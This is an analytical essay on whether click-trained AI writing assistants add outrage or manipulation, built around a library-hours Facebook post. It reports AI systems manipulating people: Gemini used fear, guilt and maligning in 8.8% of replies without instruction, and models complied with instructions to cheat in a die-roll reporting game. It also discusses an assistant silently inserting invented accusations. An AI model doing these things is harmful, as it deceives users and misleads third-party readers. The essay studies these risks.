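Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 American advertisers from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly assigned about half of them to AdLlama and the rest to the second imitation model. The AdLlama group's click rate was 6.7% higher (p = 0.0296), at roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%. The margin of error is wide, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 each instead of 16.8, though they didn't create more adverts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could also explain part of the rise in clicks, because they gave Facebook's system more texts to choose from. The trial counted all the direct-response adverts that an advertiser created, including any with text a person wrote alone. It therefore shows that access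 to AdLlama increased clicks, but not how much of the increase came from AdLlama's wording.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a measure of emotional tone or complaints, or describes a safety filter for the suggestions. The study therefore cannot show whether outrage increased. Many kinds of improvement to the adverts could have produced the extra clicks. In Jung and An's data, for example, headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks than their rivals, although an untrained model was biased towards them. The imitation models were trained partly on rewrites that posed a question. If adverts work the same way as headlines, AdLlama may have gained clicks by dropping questions or some similar feature.

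The kinds of business in the trial also give some reason to doubt that anger was the main cause. The largest categories were retail, professional services, and entertainment and media, and a shop announcing a sale usually has nobody to blame. But requests for donations also counted as direct-response adverts, and charities may have more reason to blame someone. Meta could check the trial's roughly 640,000 variations for accusations and compare the two groups. Since it assigned the models at random, a clear difference would be good evidence that training on clicks had changed the tone.

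Advertisers provide some protection, because no variation runs until they select it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future reward models could weight a text's click rate by how likely advertisers are to select it. This weighting would reduce outrage if advertisers disliked angry suggestions, but increase it if they preferred them.

Jiang and colleagues also suggest training on the results of AI-written adverts. AdLlama learned from texts that people had written, so it had click data only on tactics that advertisers had already tried. With repeated rounds of feedback, a model could try new wording and learn from the response. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an advert writer that learns from live clicks and is meant to beat the click rate of the human-written text for the same item. If an unusual accusation drew many clicks, such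 a model could repeat it in adverts for many other companies.

### What Meta has deployed since

It is unclear which model writes Meta's advert text in late 2026. *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a November talk at QCon San Francisco, presented the click-training method as applied to Facebook's system, which suggests that Meta had not abandoned it. The same month, Meta (2025) described GEM, a newer model that helps choose which adverts people see but doesn't write them. Meta trains GEM on advert content and on people's engagement with adverts and ordinary posts. Meta (2026) has since announced two general models, Muse and Muse Wonder, in its third-quarter results, but did not say there whether either one writes adverts.

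Meta has restricted the use of its generative tools on some of the subjects where outrage is most likely. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, it barred advertisers from using them for adverts about politics, elections or social issues, as well as housing, jobs, credit, health and finance. The ban covered tools that generate text, according to a CNN report on KSL NewsRadio (2023). If the ban still applies, the library campaigner probably couldn't use the tool for an advert against the council's plan. In the European Union, the campaigner couldn't buy the advert at all if Meta classed it as political. *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics from Running in the EU* (Sours, 2025) explains that Meta stopped accepting such adverts there on 6 October 2025 because of new EU rules.

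The ban limits the use of one tool, but the training method would work just as well elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues recommend it for any field with a measure of performance, including public awareness campaigns.

### Keeping the clicks without the clickbait

Upworthy's headline tests show more clearly how training on clicks can affect tone. The site randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) used these tests to study how to train a headline-writing model. A later version of the paper, *From What Works to Why It Works*, reports that standard training on the results increased the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also exaggerated more and used a narrower vocabulary. Sudhir's slides on the same research, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026), report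 a 10- to 25-fold increase in clickbait phrases.

This is strong evidence that training on real clicks can give a model a heated style that nobody requested. It is not a count of outrage, because "shocking" can introduce a surprising recipe as easily as a condemnation of an insurance company. The standard method already limited how far the model could move from its starting point, much like AdLlama's drift penalty, but this did not prevent the change.

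To address this, the researchers had a language model suggest why some headlines had beaten others, checked which explanations led to better headlines across the training data, and added the best set to the training alongside the results. Testing the explanations is important because common advice is unreliable. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, an analysis of headline experiments, found that earlier research and industry advice did not always predict whether a feature would increase or reduce clicks.

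Human evaluators preferred the new model's headlines 38% of the time and the standard model's 31.5% of the time. The new headlines also contained less clickbait and exaggeration, although the training did not target either. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure. These results come from evaluators' opinions rather than a new live test, so they don't show how the remedy would affect clicks.

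Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, apply a penalty while the model is writing instead of during training. For each possible next token, their system calculates

log P(token) + λ₁ × engagement score − λ₂ × clickbait score

P is the language model's own probability for the token. Two classifiers score the headline so far with that token added, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight their scores. With λ₂ at 1, the penalty roughly halves the probability of a token that gives the headline a clickbait score of 0.9, relative to one that gives it 0.2.

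Their definition of clickbait suits the problem of outrage well because it includes stirring up fear, outrage or excitement out of proportion to the facts, but allows a headline to emphasise feelings that the facts support. By that standard, "They broke their promise" would be acceptable in the library campaign if the council had actually broken a promise.

The published examples are less reassuring. One original headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the system turned it into a question about what was behind the investment. With the penalty, it wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" This version drops the amount and hints that somebody has cheated the public, so it is closer to outrage framing than the version written without the penalty. The clickbait classifier was trained to distinguish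 Reuters headlines from exaggerated versions by GPT-4o mini, so it may have missed insinuation in a more sober style. Aperstein and colleagues did not test the headlines on readers.

The two remedies also differ on what to avoid. The Yale paper gives the curiosity gap, where a headline withholds information to make people click, as an example of a useful explanation, while Aperstein and colleagues list it as clickbait. A company could therefore remove "shocking" from its headlines and still train its model to withhold information for clicks.

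Making text less polarising may also make it less engaging. Cheng and colleagues, whose model rewrote newspaper articles to be engaging without becoming more polarising, trained nine versions with different priorities. Raising the weight on avoiding polarisation from its lowest setting to its highest reduced polarisation by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1 points, as rated by Gemini. Their training data came from ChatGPT's ratings instead of readers' clicks, so a real publisher could lose more or less engagement than this. If the loss were similar, a company that judged its advert writer only by clicks would have little reason to accept it.

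## When help with wording becomes manipulation of the audience

An assistant trained on clicks or approval can learn wording that influences readers, sometimes by misleading them. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but on most of their accounts the outrage version of the library post would manipulate the neighbours who read it, mainly because it invents a motive for the council. An angry post about a promise the council really broke usually would not. If the assistant adds the invented motive without telling the user, it also misleads the user, who then publishes an accusation without having decided to make it.

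### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough groups. One treats it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, another as a form of trickery, and the third as pressure short of coercion.

Taken literally, bypassing reason would cover little more than subliminal messages, which a Facebook post isn't. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more influential version, defining manipulation as "hidden influence" that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Readers can easily tell that someone who opens a post with "Shameful" wants to make them angry, so that influence isn't hidden. But it is hidden if a model invented the claim that the council is "counting on us not to notice", or picked those words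 because similar posts got more shares, since readers can't easily tell either.

The definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips, whose targets usually know what is going on. Counting every appeal to emotion as bypassing reason doesn't help either. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic health warnings, but those warnings aren't obviously manipulative.

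On a trickery account, the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Readers of the outrage post may come to believe that the council is hiding its plan, feel anger that would suit a theft, and think about robbery instead of opening hours.

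Philosophers who favour trickery accounts disagree about how to judge what is faulty. In 1996 Noggle went by the influencer's own view, while others go by the facts. Suppose the resident wrongly believes that the council is concealing the cut. Noggle's standard makes this an honest mistake, while the factual standard makes it manipulation of the neighbours. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes the condition that people should not appeal to emotions they don't share. Users of drafting assistants could easily break it, as a mildly annoyed resident does by posting the furious version.

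The third group starts from cases such as a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor would be upset otherwise. An assistant could put similar pressure on the neighbours by adding "Share this if you care about our children." The line makes no false claim and contains hardly any anger, but a neighbour who scrolls past it may feel they have failed a test. It is also an obvious suggestion for request C, "Get this shared as widely as possible."

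According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's 2025 book combines trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. When people give in to pressure, their mistake is acting against their own better judgement. For example, a neighbour might think a post is unfair but share it anyway to avoid seeming indifferent.

If all four requests led to the outrage version, the neighbours would read the same words each time, so the effect on them would be the same. The requests differ in what the resident intended. With A, "Proofread this", the resident wanted only corrections. If the assistant slipped in "is stealing", the resident is a clearer target of hidden influence than the neighbours, who can at least see the words. With B, "Make this more engaging", the resident wanted a livelier post and may have accepted the accusation as part of that.

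The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. A resident making request C treats the neighbours this way if any sentence that brought shares would do. With request D, "Make people furious", the resident intends the anger itself. This is plainly manipulation if the council has done nothing to deserve the anger, but it may not be if the council has.

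### Anger that fits the facts

If the council did break a written promise, an angry post about it can be fair. Srinivasan (2018) argues in *The Aptness of Anger* that people who are angry about something see it as a moral violation that ought not to have happened, while people who are disappointed only wish it had not happened. Anger is therefore apt only if there was a real violation. The angry person must also know about the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about liking a meal would be out of proportion.

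If apt anger is required to be about the actual wrong, the outrage version can leave neighbours with anger that is not apt, even though the council had wronged them. It never mentions the broken promise, so neighbours who get angry on reading that the council is "stealing" are not angry about the promise. An assistant could correct this by putting the promise in the post. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects this requirement, but naming the wrong is sensible anyway because it lets readers check it.

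In *Haters gonna hate*, Bertram (2019) finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but notes that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. Without the promise, a parent who can only visit on Saturdays and a councillor with a shrinking budget may disagree about whether the cut is a wrong or just a bad decision, and neither would be obviously mistaken. An assistant can't settle this by checking facts, but it can spell out in the post what the council supposedly did wrong.

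A true and proportionate post that was chosen for a bad reason can count as manipulative on one account of manipulation but not on another. Suppose a model writes eight versions of a post, and a reward model trained on shares selects "They broke their promise." On a trickery account, nobody has been manipulated, because readers end up with a true belief and fitting anger. On Michael Klenk's account, which treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, the selection is manipulative because it was made without regard to whether the words gave readers a good reason for that belief and anger.

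The first verdict seems better for this post, since it is hard to say how the readers were wronged. Klenk's account is more useful for judging the system, which would have selected the false accusation if that had scored higher.

Anger can also be justified when it doesn't help. Srinivasan begins with a 1965 debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley about racial injustice in America. Buckley didn't deny the injustice, but argued that dwelling on it would harm black Americans. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique, and replies that whether anger is apt doesn't depend on its effects. If an unfaithful lover warns that their partner's anger will only lead to more cheating, that doesn't address whether the anger is justified.

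An assistant would make a similar mistake if it answered a complaint about a broken promise only by citing the finding that outrage didn't bring petitions more signatures. That finding could help the resident choose a tactic, but it is irrelevant to whether the council did wrong. Srinivasan adds that anger is a way of publicly marking a wrong and calling on others to recognise it. *Aptness Isn't Enough* (Paytas, 2022) replies that people ought to give up anger even when it is fitting.

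*Anger as an appropriate power source for social justice* (Ober, 2021) is an interview with the philosopher Myisha Cherry, who defends anger that aims to change racist beliefs, policies and behaviour. Cherry considers even this anger inappropriate when it responds to a single incident, is directed at scapegoats, or aims to eliminate people instead of unjust practices. She also warns white allies against exaggerating their anger on social media, because attention then shifts from the injustice to their feelings. An assistant that makes a supporter's post sound angrier could easily have this effect.

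According to Silva's *Review of Myisha Cherry's 'The Case for Rage'*, Cherry does not think the intensity of such anger should count against it. What looks like an overreaction may follow countless earlier encounters with racism. This conflicts with Srinivasan's condition that anger be proportionate, unless one judges proportion against the whole history. An assistant that sees only one draft may not know that the cut to Saturday hours is the fifth cut in three years, so it should be slow to treat the resident's own anger as excessive. But this does not justify adding anger that the resident hasn't expressed.

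Both philosophers focus mainly on serious, systematic injustice. Silva thinks the anger Cherry defends could plausibly have political value beyond racial injustice, but the case for such anger is much weaker in a dispute over library hours.

### Is it paternalistic to hold back?

Suppose the resident makes request C, and the assistant has evidence that blaming someone might bring more shares. If it withholds this, it makes a decision on the resident's behalf. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) criticises manipulation and paternalistic coercion partly because both replace the choices of people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less. Withholding a tip isn't coercion, but the point about knowledge still applies, because the resident may well know how these councillors respond to public anger and the assistant probably doesn't.

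The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence others. The opposite vice, on her view, includes failing to offer potentially helpful advice. Unequal power makes the objection stronger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, manipulation can be tempting for vulnerable people because they may have no other effective way to get what they want. The resident, with only a Facebook account, may be facing a council with a press office.

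However, paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. An assistant that declines to write a false accusation is protecting the neighbours and the councillors, and the resident has no special right to decide that others may be misled. The charge fits better when the assistant withholds an honest tactic because the resident might regret using it. In that case, it could name the tactic and its costs:

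> Posts that blame someone sometimes get more shares, but they may not bring more replies to the consultation and may make the councillors less willing to listen. If the council has broken a promise, the post could say so. Has it?

This informs the resident and leaves the decision to them. A silent edit hides both the tactic and its drawbacks, so anyone who objects to paternalism should object even more to silent edits.

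Advice can also steer people. An assistant that offers several versions must put one of them first, but this doesn't justify always starting with the angriest because users tend to accept it. Some defenders of "nudges", subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that they aren't manipulative because every choice has to be presented in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Timing also matters. Someone who asked for a proofread might welcome one short tip, but an offer to add blame after every draft would be nagging.

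### When an assistant removes the anger

The tests for added anger also apply when an assistant removes it. Changing "They broke their promise" to "We are disappointed" withdraws the claim that the council did something wrong, by Srinivasan's distinction. By the ideals Noggle described, readers then pay too little attention to the most relevant fact and may feel less anger than it deserves. This influence is also harder for readers to notice and question than an added accusation, because they don't see the claim that was removed.

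An AI writing assistant that softens a text without being asked can mislead the audience in much the same way as one that adds outrage without being asked. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent, since a developer who wanted polite answers may never have meant to hide anyone's wrongdoing.

Softening a writer's anger can also wrong the writer. Srinivasan calls it "affective injustice" when people must choose between feeling anger that fits an injustice and improving their situation. An assistant that makes every complaint polite makes that choice for them. In *The Case for Rage*, Cherry argues that people should not suppress anti-racist anger or replace it with "friendly emotions". Cherry (2022), in *Political Anger*, also points out the burdens that people impose when they recommend moderating anger.

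Some softening makes a post more accurate. If the council has only published a proposal, changing "is stealing" to "plans to cut" corrects a false impression. The trickery test compares the post with the facts, so a calm tone doesn't count in a post's favor. The assistant should still point out the change, because the resident may have chosen "stealing" deliberately and asked only for a proofread.

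### Who is responsible for the post

When a resident posts an accusation that an assistant proposed, the resident can say the idea came from the assistant, and the company behind the assistant can say the resident chose to publish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with algorithms that select whatever increases engagement. If manipulation requires human intentions, these systems can't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers reply that technology can manipulate in a looser sense. Another possibility is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

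This last answer suits drafting assistants because the company can fix the problem. It chooses the training signal and can compare thousands of drafts with the edited versions, while a user sees only a few. This answer also has some precedent. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Rytr, whose review-writing tool, the agency said, had turned users' vague guidance into specific, false claims.

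The company's fault doesn't excuse the resident. Baron argues that a person can manipulate others by trying to get them to do something while being reckless about the means. A resident who wants people to share a post, and writes that the council is "counting on us not to notice" without wondering whether it is true, fits this description even if they have no conscious plan to manipulate anyone.

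How good the resident's excuse is depends on what they asked for. After request A, they had little reason to check a proofread post for new accusations, though the excuse gets weaker once they know the assistant makes such changes. After request D, they can't blame the assistant for the anger, but they can reasonably complain if it invented a motive. In every case, the resident's name is on the post, so neighbours and councillors will probably blame the resident first.

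### Vague goals and cheating

Leaving the details to a machine may also make people less careful about what they ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which Americans privately observed ten die rolls and reported the results for one cent per point. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60.

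The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the die rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine report for them. Of those who used the machine, some specified what it should report for each number. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from. The last group set a dial with "maximize accuracy" at one end, "maximize profit" at the other and five settings in between.

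| How participants gave their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Specified a report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example reports | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their rates of honesty were very similar to those in the first study. The researchers argue that people avoid cheating partly so they don't have to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from a lie without spelling it out.

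The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers counted only the "maximize accuracy" setting as honest, so a person who picked one of the seven settings at random would have a 14% chance of counting as honest. A participant who moved the dial one notch, out of curiosity or as a compromise, counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on how they classified people.

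An instruction to "maximise engagement" resembles the profit setting. A resident who would be ashamed to type "accuse the council of hiding this" can ask for as many shares as possible and get a post that makes the accusation. The resemblance is even closer when a company sets engagement as a model's goal, because its staff may never read most of the resulting posts.

The comparison has limits. Participants could earn more than they had rolled only by making false reports, but a post can reach more people with a better opening line, so request C is not in itself a request to mislead. The resident can also read the draft and delete the accusation.

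Requests B and C are also in ordinary language, which produced much less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, and by their own account about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same rate as for those who had to specify each report. The dial results may therefore apply better to a "maximise reach" slider than to a conversation with a chatbot.

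The third study also tested whether agents would obey instructions to cheat. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, as Köbis and colleagues report. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they were paid to comply. In another version, where under-reporting income reduced a payment to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time.

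These models are old by late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current assistants. Still, the results suggest one way delegation could matter for request D. A human copywriter might refuse to invent a motive for the council, and a user loses that check if the assistant complies.

Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A drafting tool could follow this advice by listing any factual claims it has added beside the draft and asking the user to confirm them. The resident would then have to tick a box next to "The council hopes nobody will notice", which would make it much harder to claim ignorance than if they had only pressed "maximise reach".

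### What moves a suggestion towards manipulation

Truth should come first, because readers are entitled to it whatever the user wants. Even if a resident knowingly approves an invented claim about the council's motive, it can still mislead the neighbours. If the assistant doesn't know whether the council tried to hide the plan, it can ask the resident or leave the claim out.

A post can be accurate and still encourage too much anger. "The council may close our library on Saturdays, and this is a betrayal of a generation" contains no obvious factual error, but the second half encourages readers to react to a proposal as if it were a catastrophe. The resident writing the post may know of earlier cuts or broken promises, so the assistant should let them decide how strongly to word a justified complaint, but it has much less reason to make the wording more intense unasked.

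Telling the user about a change matters most when the user didn't request it. An assistant that writes "I added a sentence blaming the council" gives the resident a chance to take responsibility for the sentence or remove it. This is fairer to the resident, but it doesn't help a neighbour who reads only the finished post.

Whether anger belongs in the post depends on what the user wants. If the resident wants the council to account for a broken promise, anger about it is part of the message. But if the resident wants useful replies about Saturday opening, an assistant that adds anger just to get shares is using the neighbours mainly to spread the post, and may not help the resident either.

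A post can blame the council for a decision it made, but blaming the librarian who put up the notice, or newcomers who supposedly use up the town's budget, would be scapegoating, even if the post contained no rude words. An assistant that doesn't know who made the decision should find out before suggesting anyone to blame.

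## What developers' rules and tests cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. An assistant that adds an accusation while proofreading a post breaks both companies' rules, because the user didn't ask for the accusation. The rules are vaguer about what the assistant owes the post's readers.

The best-known developer test of manipulation, by Google DeepMind, has a similar gap. It measured how often a model used manipulative tactics on the person it was talking to, but did not cover text the model wrote for users to send to others. The model used these tactics in 8.8% of replies when it had a persuasive goal but no instruction to manipulate.

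### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said it wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. It built the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

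The rules about following a user's intent are the most relevant to unrequested outrage. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of a request. The model should check with users if it thinks they might not endorse their request on reflection, or if it sees an opportunity they might want. So an assistant that thinks an angrier post would help the library campaign should ask the resident before writing one.

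One of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the library case, involves a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, it could warn the resident that an angry post may put the councillors off, but it should not tone the post down without telling the resident. The example is about the sender's regret, though, and doesn't mention the recipient.

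OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, style should now depend more on users' preferences. This should help an angry resident who wants to stay angry.

The new guidance on memory is less reassuring. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that the resident's angriest post last year got the most likes. If the resident asks it to "Proofread this" (request A), using that memory to change the tone would override the request. But if the request is "Make this more engaging" (request B), ChatGPT could add anger based on that memory without mentioning it.

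The value of care in OpenAI's Model Spec gives readers some protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The post affects neighbours and councillors, but the principle is too general to settle whether the post should open with "Shameful".

OpenAI made a firmer commitment in the October 2025 version of what it calls its red lines, promising not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines have not changed since. One resident's post in a town's Facebook group is neither targeted nor large in scale, and it is meant to get more people to take part in a consultation. The promise is more relevant to a "Proofread" button that adds accusations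 to thousands of posts a day, though OpenAI could still argue that nobody was using the model to manipulate anyone, because the accusations were an unintended result of training.

The October 2025 version also barred help with manipulating the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allowed general persuasive political content. That rule would normally allow a post for the whole town, but not a version that exploited the loneliness of the town's pensioners.

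That version also told the model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. A model would break this rule if it tried, for its own reasons, to get posts shared, but not if a platform's hidden system prompt told it to.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company accepts that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore keeps fixed rules ("hard constraints") for a few especially high-stakes behaviours, which do not include persuasive writing.

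Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. Like most philosophical accounts of manipulation, this standard would allow appeals to anger about a broken promise but not about an invented motive.

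That standard mainly covers Claude's own influence on the people it deals with. When Claude drafts a post, the resident is the one addressing the neighbours. The constitution's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, and writing a persuasive text for a user doesn't count as lying. The exception is sensible because Claude couldn't otherwise help a student prepare the assigned side of a debate. But it means the strictest honesty rules don't directly protect the post's readers.

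Other passages protect readers better. Askell and colleagues list standards that a conscientious professional would follow, including not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. If Claude invented a claim that the council was hiding its plan, it would be helping to deceive the neighbours. This standard is the clearest protection for readers in either company's rules, though it does little about a true post that provokes far more anger than the facts deserve.

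The same list includes staying within the scope of the task. Askell and colleagues also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions than for what it does on request. It is therefore worse for Claude to add an accusation while proofreading than to write the same accusation when asked. The constitution has no specific rule about volunteering outrage, but this principle comes close to one.

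Anthropic's guidance on engagement is easy to misapply. Claude should not try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. This guidance concerns how often people return to Claude and why. It would count against the kind of teaser endings that ChatGPT users complained about in March 2026, but it leaves open whether Claude may help a user collect likes on Facebook.

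Businesses that build products on Claude cannot tell it to manipulate their own users against those users' interests, for example with false urgency. People who only read what those users publish are covered only by the more general standard about third parties. The constitution doesn't fully apply to some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses, so a specialised writing tool might follow different rules.

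### The four requests under these rules

The table separates what the two companies' rules state from what a reader has to infer.

| Request | What the rules state | What is left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Proofread this" | Follow the user's intent and stay within the task | That adding "shameful" goes beyond proofreading |
| B: "Make this more engaging" | Follow the spirit of the request and seek clarification when needed | Whether "engaging" includes angry |
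| C: "Get this shared as widely as possible" | Don't deceive third parties for the user | Whether true but inflammatory wording is acceptable |
| D: "Make people furious" | Persuasive writing is allowed, and the model can raise concerns | How much anger is unfair to readers |

The inference for request A is easy, and both companies would presumably accept it. Request C is the hardest because the resident has a legitimate aim, the wording may be accurate, and any harm would fall on people outside the conversation. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Request C would make a better example than most, because faithfulness to the user could conflict with care for the readers.

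The user's premise also matters with D. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reposts an OpenAI notice that the August revision of its Model Spec clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. If the resident writes "Make people furious that the council is hiding this", the assistant could reasonably ask how the resident knows the council is hiding it.

Usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a product, are stricter in places. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Read literally, that could cover even a resident who politely asks neighbours to put pressure on a council. Anthropic's narrower policy of September 2025 allowed ordinary campaign writing but prohibited uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. Neither policy treated angry campaigning differently from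 calm campaigning.

OpenAI also acts against covert influence operations, which *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes while concealing who is behind them or what they want. The company had banned ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel and its "sovereignty" index, which favoured Russia. A resident who posts under their own name does not fit this definition, even if the post is unfair. The definition would fit much better if the same resident used ChatGPT to write as 20 invented neighbours, however polite the posts were.

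### Do models follow the rules?

A published rule describes how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that measure how well models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025), an earlier study by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how the developers wanted them to behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

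*SpecEval* used each developer's own models to judge the answers. It argues that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when another of that developer's models is the judge. This is a fair minimum, but it could miss faults that the two models share. If training had led both to treat "is stealing" as a livelier phrase than "plans to cut", the judge might mark that edit as an improvement.

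The rules also limit what tests of this kind can check. A tester can check whether a model stayed within the task, since both companies ask for that. It is much harder to check whether a model was fair to a post's readers when the rules don't specify what that fairness requires.

### DeepMind's test of manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The nine studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with arguments mainly for one side, and the others talked with the model for at least five exchanges.

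The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as persuading the participant to oppose a policy. In one version, its instructions were to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, it received only the goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The second version is more relevant here because it shows which tactics a model uses to persuade when nobody has asked it to manipulate.

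The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means casting people as outsiders or running them down
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used a language model to count tactics only in the conversations about public policy. They checked the model against 5,401 human judgements.

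| Instructions to the model | Replies with at least one manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| Pursue the goal using manipulative tactics | 30.3% |
| Pursue the goal, without deception | 8.8% |

The lower figure is the rate per reply, so a participant's chance of encountering a manipulative tactic during a conversation is higher. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing one, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 0.37). The true share is probably lower, because such replies are likely to cluster in some conversations.

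Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common tactics with either set of instructions. Maligning overlaps most with outrage framing, as in a post that calls the councillors thieves. "Share this if you care about our children" would probably count as an appeal to guilt. Mentioning the real deadline of 14 March would not count as false urgency. Moral anger was not on the list of tactics, so a reply could express a lot of outrage without the judge counting it.

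### Did the tactics work?

More manipulation did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy studies, people who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to strengthen their view and to offer to sign a petition. But instructing the model to manipulate people did not significantly improve its results. An assistant that used such tactics on the resident's behalf might therefore make the post less fair without winning more replies to the consultation. In the investment and health studies, however, manipulative instructions produced a larger effect on some measures of belief.

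Akbulut and colleagues found mixed results for individual tactics. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it maligned others. This gives some reason to worry about accusations in particular. But these were correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

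The researchers also ran the test with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. A developer that relied on simulated users to save money could therefore overestimate the problem.

### From conversations to drafts

The 8.8% figure doesn't estimate how often assistants suggest outrage unprompted, because each conversation began with an instruction to persuade. The test therefore had nothing comparable to request A. The people who read the cards didn't interact with a model, so their results don't provide a rate for a model without a persuasive goal either. The goal-only version is closer to requests B and C, and the manipulative version to D.

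A drafting assistant might do better than Gemini did because it writes a single post, whereas a model in a conversation can adapt to each objection and may resort to pressure after gentler arguments fail. But it might also do worse, because the test's instructions explicitly forbade deception, and a resident who asks for a post that will get shared is unlikely to add that instruction.

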